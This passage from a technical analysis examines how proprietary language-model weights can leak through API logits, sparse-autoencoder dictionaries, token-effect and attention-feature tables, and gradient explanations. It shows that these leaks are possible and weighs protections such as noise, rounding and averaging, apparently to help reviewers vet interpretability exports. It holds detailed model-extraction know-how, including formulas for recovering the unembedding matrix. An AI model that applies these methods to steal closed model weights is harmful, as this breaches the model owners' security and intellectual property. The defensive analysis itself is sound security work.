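A randomly initialised matrix would have an error of about 2 × 10⁻², more than 30 times the largest error in the table. The estimated width is clearly wrong only for GPT-2 Small, whose final activations use 757 directions at ordinary precision. At higher precision all 768 appear, but about a dozen are very weak. The method therefore measures the support of the final activations, which is usually the whole space.

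Carlini and colleagues also recovered the widths of five closed OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed them. The researchers published three of the widths, including 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, but withheld those of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

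The unknown matrix G leaves d² numbers free. For LLaMA 7B, which has 32,000 tokens, that is 16.8 million free numbers, compared with 131 million entries in W_U. Normalisation can halve the free numbers, because most models rescale the final activation to a fixed length. This puts the activation on a sphere, which a linear map turns into an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid to the logits leaves only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) undetermined, or 8.4 million free numbers. But the fit requires solving for about d²/2 unknowns at once, and Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it only on Pythia-14M.

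They also proved that logits can't determine the rotation, the residual-stream symmetry described earlier. They suggest a possible way around this if the model stores its weights in 4 or 8 bits, because only one of the candidate matrices may then fit the permitted values. Finding that matrix is computationally hard in general, though particular cases could be easier.

Adding noise to the logits makes recovery less accurate. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) tested this on a toy model of width 64 with logits of typical size 1. With noise of size 0.0001, the error in W_U after alignment by a rotation was 0.000003. The error grew roughly in proportion to the noise and reached 0.036 when the noise was as large as the logits. Noise was much less effective at hiding the width. The drop after the 64th singular value shrank from a factor of about 25,000 to 2.6, but counting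 the singular values before the drop still gave 64 every time.

### Combining logits with a dictionary

A dictionary for the last residual-stream site is in the model's own coordinates, which the logits leave undetermined. Someone who has fitted the ellipsoid can calculate the final activations up to one unknown rotation and train their own SAE on them. In the ideal case, every column of the new dictionary is a rotated column of D. Matching d linearly independent columns to their counterparts in D would determine the rotation, and with it W_U. This needs one match fewer than the matched-direction result above, because a rotation preserves lengths and so leaves no unknown scale factors.

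Real dictionaries would match less well. SAEs trained with different seeds often share about half of their features or fewer, and the released SAE may have been trained on activations from before the final rescaling. Errors in the matched columns would carry over to the rotation. The receiver could still use the features that recur. With 40% sharing, a dictionary of 16,384 features would have about 6,500 of them, more than the 4,096 required for a model as wide as LLaMA 7B.

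### Full token-effect tables

A token-effect table makes all of this unnecessary. The full table is the product

L = W_U D,

with one row per token and one column per feature. If D has rank d, which means that its columns span the whole residual stream, then

W_U = L Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹.

This is the only matrix that fits the table. There is no leftover rotation, because D specifies the coordinates. Take a model with three tokens and a width of 2, where

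W_U = [1 0; 0 1; 1 1] and D = [1 0.6; 0 0.8].

The table is L = [1 0.6; 0 0.8; 1 1.4]. Multiplying it by D⁻¹ = [1 −0.75; 0 1.25] gives back W_U exactly.

A receiver without D is in the same position as someone with logits. Any invertible matrix G gives another solution, because (W_U G)(G⁻¹D) also equals L. In the example, the unembedding matrix could be L itself and the dictionary could be [1 0; 0 1].

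Knowing that the columns of D have length one helps only slightly. Both dictionaries in the example meet that condition. Each column adds one equation, so at least d² − M numbers remain free. For Gemma 3 27B with a million features, this lower bound is 27.9 million, compared with 28.9 million without the condition. The ellipsoid argument applies here too, but fixing the ellipsoid's shape would take d(d + 1)/2 columns, or about 14.5 million for this model.

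A table without D can also help identify the model. Finlayson and colleagues treated the subspace of possible logits as a model's signature and used it to work out which of several open-model checkpoints had produced a given output. The columns of L lie in the same subspace, so if a closed model had kept a public model's unembedding matrix, the receiver could notice the match and download the matrix.

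Gemma-2-9B, for example, has a width of 3,584 and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so W_U has 918 million entries, a tenth of the model's weights. A table for 16,384 features has 4.2 billion entries, but the columns for any 3,584 features with linearly independent directions would determine W_U. An early-layer table determines W_U just as well as a late-layer one, even though it is only a rough guide to what the features do.

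A larger dictionary also makes the recovery more accurate. If the columns of D are spread evenly across all directions, independent errors in the table produce errors in W_U that are smaller by a factor of √(M/d). With an expansion factor of 16, the errors in W_U would be about a quarter of those in the table. Rounding the scores or adding a little noise to them is therefore weak protection, although the errors in W_U would be larger along any direction that few columns cover.

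### Lists of top tokens

A list of a feature's top tokens without scores gives only inequalities, since every listed token must score higher than every unlisted one. These narrow the possible values of W_U but don't determine any entry. Doubling W_U or adding the same vector to every row leaves every list unchanged. Very small changes to single entries don't change the lists either, unless two tokens are tied.

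The size of such lists limits how much they can reveal. An ordered list of ten tokens out of 256,000 takes about 180 bits, so the lists for 16,384 features take 2.9 million bits. W_U takes 9.7 billion bits at 10.6 bits per entry, so the lists can contain at most 0.03% of the information in the matrix.

If the lists include a score beside each token, each entry gives an equation for that token's row in W_U. Ten scores for each of 16,384 features make 163,840 equations, and each row has 3,584 unknowns. The scores alone could therefore determine the complete rows of at most 45 tokens, and only if those tokens kept appearing in the lists. A reviewer who allows short lists should still track the total number of scores, because lists from many layers and dictionaries add up.

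### Normalisation in the token-effect table

The model rescales the residual stream before it applies W_U, and whoever calculates the table can include that step or leave it out. Liu and Deng include it, applying it to each column of D separately. For a column of length one the root mean square is always 1/√d, so the table becomes

L = √d · W_U diag(g) D,

where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of learned gains. The receiver recovers W_U diag(g), which is the product the model itself uses to calculate logits. If the table leaves the rescaling out, the receiver gets W_U and lacks only the d gains. Neither choice protects the matrix. In Gemma 2, where W_U is also the embedding matrix, someone who wants both uses has to separate the gains from W_U.

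For effects measured in a running model, the divisor is instead the root mean square of the whole residual stream, which changes from token to token. If a researcher measures each feature's direct effect on the logits and averages it over many tokens, each column of the table is multiplied by an unknown positive factor. The matched-direction result covers this case, so d + 1 features in general position still determine everything except one overall scale. If the measurement also includes how later layers respond, the table is no longer a linear function of D and the formula doesn't apply.

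### Feature-to-feature tables for one attention head

Tables that relate features to each other can reveal attention weights in the same way. For a head of size r, leaving out the rescaling, the scores between all pairs of features form the table

S = Dᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K D / √r.

If D is known and has rank d, the receiver can remove it from both sides and obtain B = W_Qᵀ W_K. This is a d × d matrix, but its rank is at most r, so it has only

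2dr − r²

free numbers. One way to see this is that r rows and r columns of such a matrix usually determine all the others, and those rows and columns overlap in r² entries. For d = 2 and r = 1, let W_Q = [1 2] and W_K = [3 1]. Then B = [3 1; 6 2], and the last entry has to be 6 × 1/3 = 2 once the other three are known.

The table doesn't determine W_Q and W_K separately. In the example, [2 4] and [1.5 0.5] give the same B. In general, multiplying W_Q by any invertible r × r matrix and adjusting W_K to compensate leaves S unchanged. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) likewise finds that r² of a head's 2dr query and key parameters are unidentified. This share shrinks as the head gets smaller relative to the model's width.

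The post *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* already describes such a table for each head in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, calculated from 16k features without any text. Each table has 268 million entries, but because the model has a width of 2,304 and heads of size 256, the entries depend on only 1.1 million independent numbers. A full table would therefore leave 65,536 of the head's 1.18 million query and key weights undetermined. The post lists only the strongest connections, so it reveals far less than a full table would, and Gemma's weights are already public.

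The same post has a second table per head, which shows how strongly each feature at one position promotes each feature of the next layer's SAE at another position. This table depends on the product W_O W_V. A receiver who has both sets of directions can recover that product too, but r² numbers in W_O and W_V again remain undetermined.

Most current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens. The formula for S omits this rotation and so gives the score only at distance zero. A receiver who splits B into the wrong W_Q and W_K would then get correct scores at distance zero and wrong ones at other distances. Tables for several distances would remove most of the ambiguity, because the r × r matrix would have to be compatible with every rotation. This normally reduces its free numbers from r² to r,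 or from 65,536 to 256 in Gemma 2 2B.

**Rescaling.** With the gains included, the receiver recovers diag(g) B diag(g) times a known constant, which is what the head uses. Liu and Deng checked whether the rescaling affects how features rank. Across 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, the average rank correlation between scores with and without it was between 0.88 and 0.99, depending on the layer and on whether they ranked queries or keys. So a table can be equally useful for interpretation with or without the rescaling, but the matrices recovered from it differ by the gains.

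Converting the scores in each row to attention proportions removes one constant per row. The proportions still determine the differences between scores in the same row, and d + 1 key features in general position give enough differences to determine B. In practice, most of the proportions would be close to zero, and rounding could erase them.

Attributions for single prompts are a less complete version of these tables. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the attention scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of features. For example, when the model completes a sentence about "Aunt Sally", one contribution comes from a pair of features for names of aunts and uncles. Each contribution is the product of the two features' strengths and their entry in the table, so anyone who knows the contribution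 and the strengths can calculate the entry. If they also know the two features' directions, the entry gives them one equation for B. The few published examples give only a few equations, but automatically logging all pairs over many prompts would gradually fill in the table.

So far the tables have been calculated from the weights, but a receiver might instead see only an attention network's inputs and outputs. In *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) worked out which weight settings compute the same function in attention networks of any depth that don't normalize their attention scores. For networks that do, they proved a similar result for one layer and checked deeper networks numerically.

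### The layer below the last matrix

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past the last matrix, because the layers beneath it are non-linear. Khilar used a toy model to ask whether the outputs contain the missing information at all. The model has a width of 64 and computes

x + W_out tanh(W_in x),

followed by rescaling and an unembedding matrix. W_in has 32 rows and 64 columns, or 2,048 parameters. The inputs x occupy only 8 of the 64 dimensions.

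The other 56 dimensions lie outside the support, so 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the parameters in W_in (87.5%) are free. Khilar changed them by a large amount, and the logits stayed the same up to rounding error. Adding a pair of neurons that cancel each other also had no effect, so the outputs don't determine the number of neurons.

The outputs did contain a trace of the non-linear layer. The final activations spanned 40 dimensions, so the singular values gave a width of 40 and showed nothing unusual. But the activations lay on a curved surface with fewer dimensions, just as a circle is one-dimensional but needs a plane to contain it. Khilar examined small neighbourhoods of this surface and estimated that it had 7 or 8 dimensions, close to the true 8. A surface with far fewer dimensions than the space it spans suggests a non-linear layer with few inputs, but it doesn't reveal that layer's weights.

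This result doesn't carry over directly to large models. The 87.5% share comes from using inputs that fill only 8 of 64 dimensions. If the inputs had filled 58 dimensions, only 192 parameters (9%) would have been free, and if they had filled all 64, none would have been. The effective ranks reported earlier show that residual streams in real models are much closer to full.

A working copy also doesn't need the free parameters, only the other 256. The example doesn't show how fully someone could recover those from the outputs of a deep network. Khilar did not recover them, and leaves a theorem for realistic architectures as an open problem. The observer in the toy model sees only the last layer's outputs, whereas a researcher who exports data from sites on both sides of an MLP gives the receiver much more information.

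### Gradients

Gradients can reveal weights beyond a non-linear step. Interpretability researchers often use them to estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that such explanations can be used to reconstruct the model. For a linear model y = w · x, the gradient of y with respect to x is w, so one gradient reveals all the weights.

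For a network with one layer of ReLU neurons, the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' contributions, where each neuron's contribution is its incoming weights times its outgoing weight. In the earlier network, y = 3ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both neurons are active at (3, 1), and the gradient is (3, 3) + (1, −1) = (4, 2). At (1, 3) only the first is active, and the gradient is (3, 3). The difference between the two gradients, (1, −1), is the second neuron's contribution.

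Milli and colleagues search along a random line for points where the gradient jumps, and each jump gives one neuron's contribution up to its sign. They then use the network's outputs to determine the signs. For a network with h neurons, the method needs on the order of h log h gradients and function values, regardless of the number of inputs. It recovers the products of incoming and outgoing weights, which are enough for a working copy.

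The proof assumes that the neurons' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, so there can't be more neurons than inputs. Transformer MLPs usually break this condition because they have more neurons than inputs. Many models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their gradients change gradually, with no jumps to find.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that gradients help even when the proof doesn't apply. Milli and colleagues trained copies to match a model's gradients as well as its predictions. A copy of a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, but needed 1,000 without them. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries needed about tenfold. These experiments measured the copy's accuracy, not how close its weights were to the original's.

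Gradients matter especially for releases that include a dictionary, because the dictionary alone leaves every weight after its site undetermined, and the gradient of an output at that site depends on exactly those weights. A feature's gradient attribution is usually its strength times the component of the gradient along d_i. Dividing by the strength gives that component, and components along d independent directions give the whole gradient. But only a few dozen features are active on a single token, so a list of their attributions covers a small part of the gradient. A researcher who also exports derivatives for inactive features would be exporting full gradients.

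The search for jumps also requires choosing the inputs, which the receiver of a finished file can't do. A researcher who can set activations inside the enclave could run the search there, so a reviewer should ask how the researcher chose the inputs.

Averaging gradients helps hide the weights only if it mixes very different inputs. Milli and colleagues tested explanations that average the gradient over small random changes to one image, and copies of the model learned from them almost as quickly as from unaveraged gradients. An average over a broad collection of text would hide much more. In the two-neuron network, if the first neuron is active on three quarters of the inputs and the second on half, the average gradient is (2.75, 1.75), which doesn't show how much each neuron contributed. Separate averages for many narrow groups of prompts could make it possible to recover those contributions.
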